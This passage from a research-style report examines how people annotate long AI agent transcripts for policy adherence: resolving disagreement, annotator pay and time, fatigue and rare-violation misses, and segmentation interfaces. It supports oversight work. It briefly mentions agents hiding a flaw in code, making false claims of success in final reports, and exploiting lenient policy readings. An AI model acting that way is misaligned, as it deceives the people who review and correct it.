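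Rewriting the specification has limits. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that even experts find it hard to write rubrics that cover every edge case, and *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites earlier work in which better guidelines didn't resolve ambiguous cases. Adding boundary cases with their expected labels, as *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) recommends, may help more than adding definitions. General rules of interpretation, such as letting a specific clause override a general one, could also help. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows such rules from American law and reports early promise in making models' interpretations more consistent, but nobody seems to have tested them on annotators of long transcripts.

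Rewriting only the annotators' guideline can also change what the labels measure. If only the guideline defines a failed attempt as a change, the labels measure adherence to the guideline rather than to the policy. The developer or operator should decide whether a failed attempt counts and put the decision in the specification. Earlier labels on the same clause then need to be reviewed. Calibration can sometimes raise agreement without new wording, as it did on LongRCA Bench, where the definitions stayed the same.

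Majority vote takes less work and corrects independent slips well. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. But majority vote works badly when most annotators miss the same thing. If each has a 40% chance of noticing a violation, the majority finds only 35% of violations, fewer than one annotator alone. An annotator who can point to the violated clause should therefore outweigh two who missed the violation.

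When annotators interpret a clause differently, the result of a vote depends mostly on who happened to be on the panel. Suppose 60% of the available annotators read a clause strictly and the rest read it leniently. A panel of three would return the strict verdict 65% of the time, and two separate panels would contradict each other on the same transcript about 46% of the time, even though each panel's majority label would look settled.

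Expert adjudication at least produces a reason for the decision. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, combines it with voting. In the final stage, three workers label each item, and a senior researcher decides when all three disagree, which happened in 152 of 3,600 cases (4.2%). This saves expert time, but the expert never sees a case where two workers made the same mistake.

The same researcher also reviewed 57 questions that had received inconsistent labels at different stages, to find out why. The team removed 21 of them because they were faulty. The other 36 were valid but fitted more than one category, so the team kept them with a flag. Finding the cause of a disagreement is a better use of an expert than only choosing the winning label. But if a case is ambiguous, even an expert can't tell which label is right, and choosing one amounts to making policy. Adjudicators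 of adherence labels should therefore record their rulings so that the next adjudicator doesn't decide a similar case the opposite way.

Another option is to keep every annotator's label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) argues that majority voting can suppress the views of annotators whose experience is relevant but uncommon. The spread of labels also shows which items are hard. On UPHELD, a yes-or-no LLM judge scored 0.93 against the human answer when all five annotators agreed, and about 0.76 when the most common answer had only two votes. For long transcripts, though, a project can rarely afford five annotators, and a split of two to one is weak evidence of how a larger group would divide. Oversights also need correcting first, because a label from someone who never saw the cabin clause doesn't reflect a minority view about it.

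Accepting several valid answers is fairest to the model when the text supports them. The airline policy lets an agent offer compensation after "changing or cancelling" a reservation. Three models read this as requiring the customer to change or cancel something first, and they failed all 12 runs of one task because the benchmark's answer assumed the more lenient reading. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* calculates that removing the seven tasks with such problems would raise GPT-5's success rate on the airline tasks from 60.0% to 64.5%, but the other two models' rates by less than one percentage point each. The choice of reading therefore distorted the comparison between models.

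A lenient scheme can also excuse too much, since almost any clause has a second reading if someone looks hard enough. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* accepts a second reading only if a competent human agent could defend the same decision from the text. An annotator could apply that standard by writing down the reading under which the model complied. If a model always follows whichever reading requires less work, the recorded readings will show the pattern even though every label is "complies".

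## Who annotates, how long it takes and what it costs

Few people can judge whether an agent's reading of a policy is defensible, because the annotator has to know the policy, understand the subject of the transcript and follow the record of what the agent did.

### Three kinds of expertise

Knowing the specification means knowing which clauses exist and how they interact. In the airline run, only an annotator who remembered the cabin clause would object to the offer at step 25. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the task itself. An annotator needs little of it to follow a flight change, but must be a programmer to judge whether an agent hid a flaw in a payment system. Reading logs is a separate skill. The agent in the airline run misread the software's $725 charge as a payment problem, and an annotator unused to tool outputs could easily make the same mistake.

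Careful question design can reduce the expertise an annotator needs. Smith and colleagues told their Prolific annotators that they didn't have to be experts. If a conversation kept mentioning GDPR, the EU's data protection law, they only needed to know that the agents were supposed to follow it. The interface listed what counted as a yes and what didn't beside each question. With this guidance, non-experts can judge whether one agent threatened another, but not whether a proposal complied with GDPR. An annotator who judges one clause at a time also doesn't need to know the whole specification, unless another clause contains an exception to it.

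### Who has supplied the labels

Crowdworkers have mostly judged single replies and short conversations, as in SpecEval. People with technical training usually annotate long agent runs. LongRCA Bench used graduate students in computer science, and TRAIL used four people experienced in software engineering and log debugging. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three practitioners, with experience ranging from five to more than ten years, each labelled all 289 runs.

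Researchers also do much of the annotation themselves. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents among four members of their team. Five members of the *ATBench* team reviewed the labels on all 1,000 of its runs, with two reviewers for each run and a third to settle disagreements. Researchers know their own definitions better than recruited annotators would, but the results they hope for may bias their judgments.

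Annotators in these studies were chosen for their technical knowledge or because they were available. None seems to have been chosen for knowing a developer's specification, which is reasonable for error labels but a limitation for adherence labels. The people who know a specification best are probably the staff who maintain it, and there can't be many of them.

There is little direct evidence on whether experts agree with each other more often than crowdworkers do. *SAGA* (2024), which collected judgments about short stories, found that adding an expert's ratings to the crowdworkers' changed agreement by only 1% to 9%. However, the only expert was the paper's first author, who rated a fifth of the items, so the result doesn't show how well experts agree with each other. *The Next Chapter* (2023) found large disagreements among crowdworkers who rated stories, and suggested hiring professional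 writers or English teachers instead, but didn't test this. The crowdworkers had seen only two worked examples and had no detailed training, so lack of training may have contributed to the disagreement as much as lack of expertise.

For long agent runs, nobody seems to have given both groups the same transcripts. Experts find the work hard. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three specialists in AI agents labeled the 184 failed runs of the Who&When dataset, and each marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain.

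### Minutes per transcript

TRAIL gives the fullest published account of annotation time. Deshpande and colleagues report that annotating a run took 30 minutes on average for research tasks and 40 minutes for software tasks. Machine-learning researchers then spent at least twice as long verifying each run, in four independent rounds of about 20 minutes each, which brought the total to about 110 minutes for research tasks and 120 minutes for software tasks. These totals exclude any checking of information outside the transcript, such as whether a web page contained what the agent reported. The Who&When specialists did have to visit websites to find out whether information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run.

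Short material is much faster to annotate. In *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026), 12 computer science researchers each rated 60 short dialogues in an average of 56 minutes. The next table compares that with the time one person spent on a longer transcript.

| Material | Average length | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|
| Short dialogues, Züfle and colleagues | Not stated | 1 |
| Automatically built agent teams, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | 8 steps | 14 |
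| Hand-built agent teams, same study | 33 steps | 31 |
| Research tasks, Deshpande and colleagues | 8 steps | 30 |
| Software tasks, same study | 33 steps | 40 |
| Five kinds of task, LongRCA Bench | 156 steps | 30 to 40 |
| Conversations between agents, Smith and colleagues | At most 8 or 12 turns | 10 to 40 |

Annotators spent about as long on a 156-step run as on a 33-step one. Within each of the two studies that report times for shorter and longer runs, an extra step added between 25 and 41 seconds. At those rates, a 156-step run would take an hour and a half to almost two hours. The actual time was shorter partly because datasets count steps differently, and because the LongRCA Bench annotators had machine-written summaries to help them navigate and were looking for only one error. People may also be unwilling to spend more than about half an hour on one transcript, however long it is.

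### Rates of pay

Crowdworkers earn the least in most of these studies. Zheng and colleagues paid their Prolific participants $12 an hour. Smith and colleagues paid £3, £5 or £8 per transcript, depending on its length, adding more where necessary to bring pay to at least £12.71 an hour.

Students' pay varies more. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a study of how people annotate narratives, paid its final group of students about €18.30 an hour, above the standard rate for student assistants of €13.52 to €15.21. *MRMR* (2025), which needed annotators with a degree in the right subject, paid a base rate of $7 an hour, which it describes as competitive with teaching assistants' pay at their universities.

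*ORCA* (2026) paid $24 an hour to people with five to ten years' experience in data science, who translated code and checked the translations. That would be low pay for an experienced data scientist in the United States. Deshpande and colleagues paid $12.66 per run, which is $19 to $25 an hour if it covers only the 30 or 40 minutes of annotation. Over the full 110 or 120 minutes, it would be less than $7 an hour, so they presumably paid for verification separately.

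The payment method may matter as much as the amount. A flat fee per transcript rewards annotators for skimming, and the reward is greater for longer transcripts. Smith and colleagues' length bands and top-ups reduce that incentive. In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), annotators looked for contradictions between pairs of peer reviews. Because the reviews varied so much in length and difficulty, the project paid for time, which removed the incentive to skim. Each pair took 30 to 40 minutes, about as long as a LongRCA Bench run, although peer reviews are normally only a few pages long.

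### What "reading the whole transcript" can mean

A failed run in *SearchAuditor* averages 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. At 0.75 words per token, that is about 49,000 words, which takes almost three and a half hours to read at an ordinary 240 words per minute. Tool outputs such as search results and web pages account for 49,100 of the tokens. Reading only the rest, mostly the agent's own reasoning, would still take 50 minutes. GLM-5.2's failed runs are longer, averaging 118,300 tokens, or more than six hours of reading.

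The runs in LongRCA Bench average about 182,000 characters. At six characters per word, including the space, one takes just over two hours to read. The averages for each kind of task are very different:

- Runs on service tasks average about 23,000 characters, or 16 minutes of reading, so an annotator could read one in full and still have time to think.
- Coding runs average about 450,000 characters, or more than five hours. The shortest, at 117,000 characters, takes about 80 minutes, and the longest, at 1.2 million, about 14 hours.

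To get through an average coding run in 30 to 40 minutes, an annotator would have to read about 1,900 to 2,500 words per minute, eight to ten times the ordinary speed. Coding runs may have taken longer than the typical time, and annotators don't read every part of a log at the same pace. They can pass over a long file listing in a second, but may need ten minutes for a dozen lines of unfamiliar code. Even so, these annotators must have been navigating and skimming, with close reading around the steps that looked important. Zhang and colleagues say that they reviewed the complete history, which can only mean that they had all of it available and looked through it. Liang and colleagues call reading every run from end to end "prohibitively slow", and had a language model suggest where to look first.

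Skimming does little harm to violation labels, because the annotator can quote the evidence and anyone can check it. It is a much bigger problem for "complies" labels, whose value depends on what the annotator read.

One option is to specify what an annotator has to read for each clause. To check the airline's ban on subjective comments, an annotator needs to read every message to the customer but can ignore the flight listings. For a clause on honesty, they need to read every factual statement the agent made and the tool output that supports it. "Complies, after reading all messages to the customer" is a narrower but clearer claim than "complies". For a clause about the overall tone of a relationship, the annotator may have to read the whole conversation.

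*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) shows how long a more complete reading takes. Two professional annotators with master's degrees in computer science each read 20 research runs in full, along with the web pages the agents had used. They then gave a verdict on every action and factual claim, about 440 per run, in a spreadsheet with one row for each. Kappa was 0.83 before they discussed their differences. The verdicts took each annotator 25 to 50 hours, or 75 to 150 minutes per run. That is exactly 10 to 20 seconds per verdict, so the figure may leave out the initial reading.

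### A budget for 500 transcripts

Suppose a developer wants adherence labels for 500 agent transcripts of about the same length as those in LongRCA Bench. The budget below rests on these assumptions:

- A label takes 35 minutes, the middle of LongRCA Bench's typical range, and covers a short list of clauses in one pass.
- Annotators earn $25 an hour, close to what *ORCA* paid.
- With two independent labels per transcript, 30% of transcripts need adjudication. *OpenClawBench* (2026), in which two people labelled anomalies in agent runs, needed 42 adjudications for 140 cases.
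- An adjudicator spends 20 minutes on a transcript, as long as one of TRAIL's verification rounds, and earns $50 an hour. That rate is a guess.
- Recruitment, training, platform fees, software and management are extra.

| Plan | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One label per transcript | 292 | $7,300 |
| Two labels per transcript | 583 | $14,600 |
| Two labels and adjudication | 633 | $17,100 |
| One annotator reads every word, with no extra time to judge | 1,054 | $26,400 |
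| TRAIL's procedure for software runs, with verifiers at $50 an hour | 1,000 | $41,700 |

Double labelling is the main extra expense, and adjudication adds only $2,500. That figure assumes annotators disagree on 30% of transcripts, which may be too low, since pairs of annotators on LongRCA Bench chose different steps about 60% of the time. At that rate adjudication would cost $5,000. A cheaper plan, at about $9,250 in total, is to give a second label to a random 100 transcripts and adjudicate only those. This still measures agreement, but less precisely, and it leaves the other 400 labels unchecked.

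Pay and the number of clauses affect the cost more than adjudication does. At Zheng and colleagues' $12 an hour, labeling each transcript once would cost $3,500, if crowdworkers could do the job. Checking all 46 statements that SpecEval extracted from the April 2025 Model Spec, at only one minute each, would more than double the time per transcript. The cost of finding each transcript with a violation also depends on how common they are. If 5% of the transcripts contained a violation, the developer would pay nearly $300 for each one, even if the annotators found all 25.

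A leading AI company could easily afford any of these sums, though a university group might not. The company would probably have more trouble finding suitable annotators and waiting for them to finish. *When Reviews Disagree* capped annotation at six hours a day to limit fatigue. Under that cap, five annotators would need about four weeks to label all 500 transcripts twice. A new model or a rewritten clause could make some of that work out of date before they finished.

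### How cost shapes the data

Researchers usually limit annotation time and cost by labeling fewer transcripts or collecting fewer labels for each, and they often leave out the long transcripts. For Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues ran Magentic-One, a ready-made team of five agents, on 30 random tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. They left out the other tasks because Magentic-One's long logs were too complex to annotate. LongRCA Bench has only one label for most of its runs. *SearchAuditor* used a single annotator for every run, so its labels provide no measure of agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* collected three labels for every run, which took about 346 expert-hours, and has a smaller dataset as a result.

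The effect on length is clearest in conversations where the annotator decides when to stop. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations in which 11 people talked to a model about subjects such as money, friends and politics, and then annotated every turn themselves. The participants knew what they had felt and wanted, which gave their labels unusual authority. Each conversation needed at least five exchanges and had no maximum.

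Each exchange required at least 32 answers and one written reply from the participant. Participants first reviewed any changes of mood they had marked, then answered at least ten yes-or-no questions twice, once for what the model did and once for what they would have preferred. The model then wrote a second reply based on those preferences, and the participant wrote a third. Finally, participants compared the three replies in pairs, giving an overall preference and answering three specific questions for each pair. The shortest permitted conversation, five exchanges, therefore required at least 160 answers and five written replies. A 20-exchange conversation would have required at least 640 answers and 20 written replies, all in the same session.

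Only 38 of the 200 conversations went beyond six turns, which Lubrano and colleagues attribute to the burden of annotating each turn. This burden apparently still discouraged long conversations even though they had used a language model to suggest which questions applied, so that participants didn't have to consider all 36 every time.

The lack of long conversations may matter, because even in these short ones the tested models classified the original model's behaviour less accurately in the last third of the turns (83.2%) than in the first (86.6%). Lubrano and colleagues found no significant difference between conversations of up to six turns and longer ones, but a split at six turns is weak evidence about what happens at turn 50.

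## Fatigue, lapses of attention and rare violations

An annotator who has spent half an hour on one transcript probably reads step 140 less carefully than step 10, and the tenth transcript of the day less carefully than the first. Psychologists have studied four separate effects that can impair such work, some of which can affect even a fully rested person. The differences matter because a remedy for one effect can make another worse.

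### Tiredness and monotony

The broadest effect is decline with time on task, in which people who work for a long time without a pause tend to become slower or less accurate, whatever they are doing. No single experiment established this effect. The vigilance decrement is a narrower effect, in which people who monitor something uneventful notice fewer of the rare signals as time passes.

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the founding experiment on vigilance to find out why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how observers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate,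 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or even removed the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about why observers detect fewer signals over time. Observers may become worse at telling signals from everything else (a loss of sensitivity), or they may want more evidence before they report anything (a stricter criterion). Two 1963 studies that tried to separate these explanations reached opposite conclusions. Klein and Feltmate also consider a simpler possibility, that observers stop paying attention for a while. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, the most recent studies point mainly to a stricter criterion and to such lapses.

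Mackworth's clock is a poor model of transcript annotation in one respect, because a double jump is over in a moment while a transcript stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where the image remains until the reader moves on. An annotator can scroll back, but will only do so if something makes them suspect that they missed a violation.

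Reading is also more demanding than watching a clock. Hemmerich and colleagues compare vigilance to driving on an empty highway, and sustained attention to driving through a city at rush hour. Following an agent through unfamiliar code is more like city driving. The vigilance research probably applies best to more monotonous work, such as skimming the fortieth near-identical file listing, which is more like driving on the empty highway.

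### Misses when violations are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, regardless of how long they have been working. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues established it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using simulated baggage screening. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%.

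The best recent summary is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It combines 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a low rate of targets (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The meta-analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

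An annotator who starts to require more evidence before flagging a turn can miss many more violations, even if they can still tell violations from compliant turns as well as before. In the standard signal detection model, for example, an annotator who catches 84% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of compliant turns could end up catching 58% and wrongly flagging 4%.

Boredom may explain part of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for others. The researchers followed a quarter of the searches with a question about whether the person had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in several of the analyses they wandered more when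 targets were rare. Once the statistical models accounted for mind wandering, target rarity often added little. Dewis and colleagues don't claim that mind wandering explains the whole effect, since rival models fitted almost as well and two decades of earlier work suggest that rarity also has a direct effect.

People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. In a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency.

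This is a bad sign for anyone checking a long specification. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain one violation each, spread evenly over the 46 statements that *SpecEval* extracted from the Model Spec. Each statement is then violated in only about 0.1% of transcripts. An annotator might stay alert to the few kinds of violation that appear often and rarely notice the others. The comparison is loose, because game players look at pictures under time pressure and annotators read at their own pace, but it is still a reason to ask annotators about a few clauses at a time.

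### A standard that widens

Rare violations can also have the opposite effect. In prevalence-induced concept change, people count more borderline cases when clear ones become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots each, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had earlier said were not. Students who saw a steady mix judged the dots the same way throughout.

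The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. It also persisted when they asked people to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent, although the bonus seems to have reduced the drift somewhat. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

Another of their experiments is closer to adherence labelling because participants applied a loose standard to written material, much as an annotator does with a clause on honesty or care. Participants acted as an ethics board and accepted or rejected 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

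A rise in false alarms can hide a model's improvement from its developer. Suppose a new model halves the share of episodes with a violation, from 10% to 5%, and annotators flag 90% of those episodes for both models. If they also flag 2% of compliant episodes for the old model but 7% for the new one, they flag about 11% of all episodes in each case, and the new model looks no better.

Feedback seems to determine whether rare violations make annotators miss more or flag more. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) ran the same letter search with and without feedback. The 106 people who learned after each search whether they were right missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 who got no feedback didn't reliably miss more, but they reported more targets that weren't there. People who keep hearing that "no" was correct learn that targets are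 rare, while people without feedback may worry after a run of "no" answers that they are overlooking something.

Most annotators get no feedback after each label, because nobody yet knows the right answer. This suggests that a widening standard is the bigger danger, at least for vague clauses. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, note that the widening is robust for loosely defined categories but weaker and less consistent where a clear standard exists. A rule against being preachy leaves plenty of room for widening, unlike the airline's rule on cabin class.

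However, annotators may know from experience that violations are rare, and Lyu and colleagues cite studies in which knowing this made people more reluctant to report a target, even without feedback. Levari's students also knew that blue dots were becoming rarer, but they became more willing to call dots blue. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict for any particular clause, so a project has to measure it.

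In Lyu and colleagues' own experiment, novices judged whether blood cells were abnormal. Twelve of them first did a block with feedback that ended with 240 trials in which only 20% of the cells were abnormal. They remained reluctant to call cells abnormal for the next 120 trials, which had no feedback, even though half of those cells were abnormal. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports similar persistent effects for images of skin lesions. A calibration round in which supervisors correct labels on mostly compliant transcripts could therefore teach annotators to overlook violations in the main round.

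### What annotators skip

All of these experiments except the one with research proposals used images or simple displays. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read text while annotating it. Each of 300 people recruited through Prolific compared ten pairs of chatbot replies and chose the more helpful reply in each. The text was blurred except around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed roughly which words a person had read and for how long.

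Pairs of annotators who agreed had covered about the same share of the words on average (58%) as pairs who disagreed (57%). Nobody would reach 100%, because readers barely pause on words such as "the". Pairs who disagreed read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Returning to a passage was associated with agreement, but going back and forth between the two replies was associated with disagreement, probably because the annotator couldn't decide.

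These results suggest that skimming does not always harm labels. In this task, slow reading was more likely to reflect a difficult choice than better work. Rejecting every label from a fast reader could therefore discard good labels.

But the task in de Langis and colleagues' study was a short preference judgment. The prompt and both replies together averaged 356 words, after the researchers excluded the longest tenth of the material. An average run in LongRCA Bench is about 85 times as long. An annotator can also settle a preference early, after one obviously bad paragraph, whereas a label of "complies" requires checking everything that could contain a violation. The study also measured agreement, which was low (an alpha of 0.25), rather than accuracy.

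Where annotators skipped words is therefore more worrying than how many they skipped. They seldom skipped words at the start of a reply but skipped more towards the end, especially in the reply they rejected. An agent reports what it has done at the end of a run, and false claims of success often appear there. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of a text, which would be easy to adapt to transcripts.

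Ten short pairs are too few to show whether people speed up or become careless over a working day, and the study doesn't compare the early pairs with the late ones. Models are slightly less accurate on the later turns of *AttuneBench*, which is an indirect hint of fatigue. Participants may have grown tired of labelling their own conversations, but the later turns may also be harder to classify.

### One long transcript or a day of short ones

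The four effects depend on different things, so a long transcript and a queue of short ones should cause different problems.

| Effect | Within one long transcript | Across a day of short ones |
|---|---|---|
| Decline with time on task | Likely, and worst for the last steps | Likely, and worst for the last transcripts |
| Vigilance decrement | Possible in long stretches of routine tool output | Less likely, because each transcript brings a new situation |
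| Misses of rare violations | Likely if few steps contain a violation | Likely if few transcripts contain one |
| Widening standard | Possible if the annotator judges every turn | Likely if violations become rarer, for example after a model update |

The longer a conversation is, the rarer a single violation is among its turns. If half of a set of 200-turn conversations contain one violation each, an annotator who judges whole conversations sees a violation in 50% of them, while one who judges turn by turn sees a violation in one of every 400 turns, or 0.25%. The search experiments don't show which rate matters more to a person reading a transcript.

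Within a long transcript, fatigue is also confounded with position. If annotators flag fewer violations in the last 50 steps, the agent may have behaved better or the annotators may have paid less attention, and the labels alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The widening effect takes many judgments to appear. Levari's participants made between 240 and 1,000, and in the dot experiments they made them all in one laboratory visit. An annotator who gives one verdict per 35-minute transcript makes about ten in a six-hour day. Any drift would have to build up over weeks, and the experiments don't show whether it lasts from one day to the next.

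None of this comes from agent transcripts, so applying it to them is extrapolation. The nearest observations concern people supervising agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task with a coding assistant went on, and who overlooked details in its output. It also cites interviews in which 17 developers described checking agents' work with spot checks and rules of thumb. A study of four engineers can show that engagement falls but not how fast, and unlike annotators, the engineers had a task to finish.

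Published results on failed runs probably understate the problem of rare violations, because annotators of failed runs had a reason to keep looking until they found an error. An adherence annotator who has read 30 compliant transcripts in a row has much less reason to search the next one. But practice can outweigh fatigue over a whole project, which may be why agreement among LongRCA Bench's annotators rose between rounds.

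### Countermeasures

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's half-hour break is one example, and Klein and Feltmate describe a study in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the loss of detections and the slowing of responses. In a long transcript, though, an annotator may forget an instruction from turn 5 during a break. Breaks between transcripts avoid this problem. Within a transcript, it would make sense for annotators to stop when the agent finishes a subtask, and to write down any instructions still in force.

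Limits on the working day have weaker support. The six-hour cap in *When Reviews Disagree* was a sensible precaution, but it had not been tested. The performance of Mackworth's observers declined most in their first half hour. A daily cap would do little about that kind of decline, though it may well prevent exhaustion.

Making people look for longer has often failed to help them find rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several interventions that didn't remove the low-prevalence effect, including forcing searchers to wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they hadn't yet looked at. A rule that annotators must scroll through every step may therefore help less than expected.

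Randomising the order of transcripts stops fatigue from mainly affecting one model's labels, though it doesn't reduce fatigue. It should also help keep annotators' standard steady. If they label all of the old model's transcripts before the new model's, they may see violations become rarer, which is the condition that led Levari's participants to widen their concepts. Mixing the two sets keeps the rate of violations roughly constant, and Levari's participants didn't drift when the rate was constant. Steps within a transcript have to stay in order, so randomising can't correct for fatigue there. For clauses that a single turn can violate, having a second annotator start halfway through the transcript is a partial substitute.

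Planting known violations is the most promising way to reduce misses. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a rare T among Ls. Adding 50 displays with known targets and feedback to 250 ordinary ones raised the share of targets found in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking, the share rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback alone.

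The benefit was also limited to the kind of target that was planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were Ts, they found no more Os than before. Planted breaches of the cabin rule would probably not help annotators notice that an agent had failed to ask for a user ID, so a project would need to plant breaches of every clause that matters.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of common targets with feedback raised detection, and these also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

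Planting violations is cheaper than adding a second reader, though. At Becker's ratio of one planted case to five real ones, a project with 500 transcripts would need 100 planted ones. At 35 minutes each and $25 an hour, labelling them would cost about $1,460, compared with $7,300 for a second label on all 500. Making the planted cases is harder. If someone edits step 25 of a 156-step run to break a rule, later steps may stop making sense, and annotators may learn to spot the editing instead of the violation. The share of planted violations that annotators catch also gives a direct estimate of the share of real violations of the same kind that they find. The project must leave the planted cases out when it calculates prevalence.

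Feedback on ordinary transcripts is harder to recommend. Feedback reduced the decline Mackworth observed and can prevent a standard from widening, but Caruso and colleagues found that giving it after every trial makes the low-prevalence effect larger. Giving feedback mainly on planted violations is probably safer, because feedback on ordinary transcripts would almost always confirm that nothing was wrong.

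Having the same person relabel transcripts can reveal drift, though it doesn't prevent it. Agreement between annotators may not reveal it, because two people who work through the same queue can drift together and still agree. Levari and colleagues detected drift by comparing how people judged the same colours early and late. A project can do the same by putting 20 early transcripts back into the queue near the end, without telling annotators which ones they are.

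Borderline transcripts work best for this because judgments of them shifted as the concepts widened in the experiments, while judgments of clear cases hardly changed. The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose an annotator changes nine of the 20 labels. If eight go from "complies" to "violates" and one goes the other way, the annotator's idea of a violation has probably widened, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. If the changes split about evenly, carelessness or an unclear clause is more likely. Annotators may remember a striking transcript and repeat their old label, so the test will tend to understate the drift.

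## Interfaces that segment and summarise transcripts

A project may do better to change what annotators look at than to make them look for longer, which doesn't reliably help them find rare violations. A raw log can contain a few important sentences among thousands of lines of flight lists, file listings and web pages. An interface can restructure the log, divide it into segments or add navigation summaries, but each of these also hides something from the annotator.

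| Kind of help | What the annotator gets | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | The full text in a clearer layout, with search | Collapsed text, until someone opens it |
| Segmentation | The full text in shorter stretches | Links between one stretch and another |
| Navigation summary | A short description of each stretch | Exact wording, figures, and anything the summary leaves out |

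Potato, a general annotation tool, restructures transcripts by displaying each step as a card, coloured by whether it contains the agent's reasoning, an action or the action's result. Annotators can collapse the results. In the airline run, that would hide the long lists of flights, but also the balance of the certificate that the agent tries to use at step 35. Annotators can find the balance in seconds by searching for it, but search helps much less if they don't already suspect a problem with the certificate.

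Segmentation would divide the same run into phases, such as rebooking the flights, pricing business class and trying to pay. This would give annotators sensible places to take a break. However, the payment phase looks like a series of unlucky problems unless the annotator connects it to the offer in the pricing phase.

A navigation summary removes the most information but also saves the most reading, since an annotator can decide from a sentence or two whether to open a stretch of the transcript.

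### How one algorithm divides a run

Zhang and colleagues published detailed segmentation rules as part of an automatic method for finding the decisive error in LongRCA Bench's runs. The rules count steps and characters and look for certain markers in the log:

- **Length.** A new segment starts when the next step would take the current one past 32,000 characters. A segment can also have at most 80 steps of its own.
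- **Handoffs and completed work.** A segment can end when an agent finishes its work or passes instructions to another agent, provided that the segment already has at least eight steps and 10,000 characters.
- **Test results.** A segment can end just before a checking agent's verdict changes, for example from "fail" to "pass". This requires 10,000 characters but no minimum number of steps.
- **Change of speaker.** Once a segment passes 24,000 characters, an ordinary change of speaker can end it.
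- **Overlap.** Every segment after the first also includes up to five steps from the end of the previous one.

A language model then summarises each segment and lists steps that may have contributed to the failure. It receives the task with each segment, so it always has the user's instructions. Given a second prompt, the model groups neighbouring segments that serve the same subgoal into phases. Finally, it identifies the decisive error using a prompt that contains the original text of up to 80 candidate steps and relevant handoff instructions. An average coding run in LongRCA Bench has about 450,000 characters, so it needs roughly 15 segments and 17 calls to the model.

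Zhang and colleagues designed the segments for models, not for human readers. At ordinary reading speed, a person would need about 22 minutes to read 32,000 characters, which is most of the time annotators typically spent on a whole run. The rules also suit teams of agents better than conversations. A chat between one user and one model has no handoffs and usually no checking agent, so the algorithm would mostly cut it by length, at a change of speaker. A person would probably prefer a cut where the user changes the subject.

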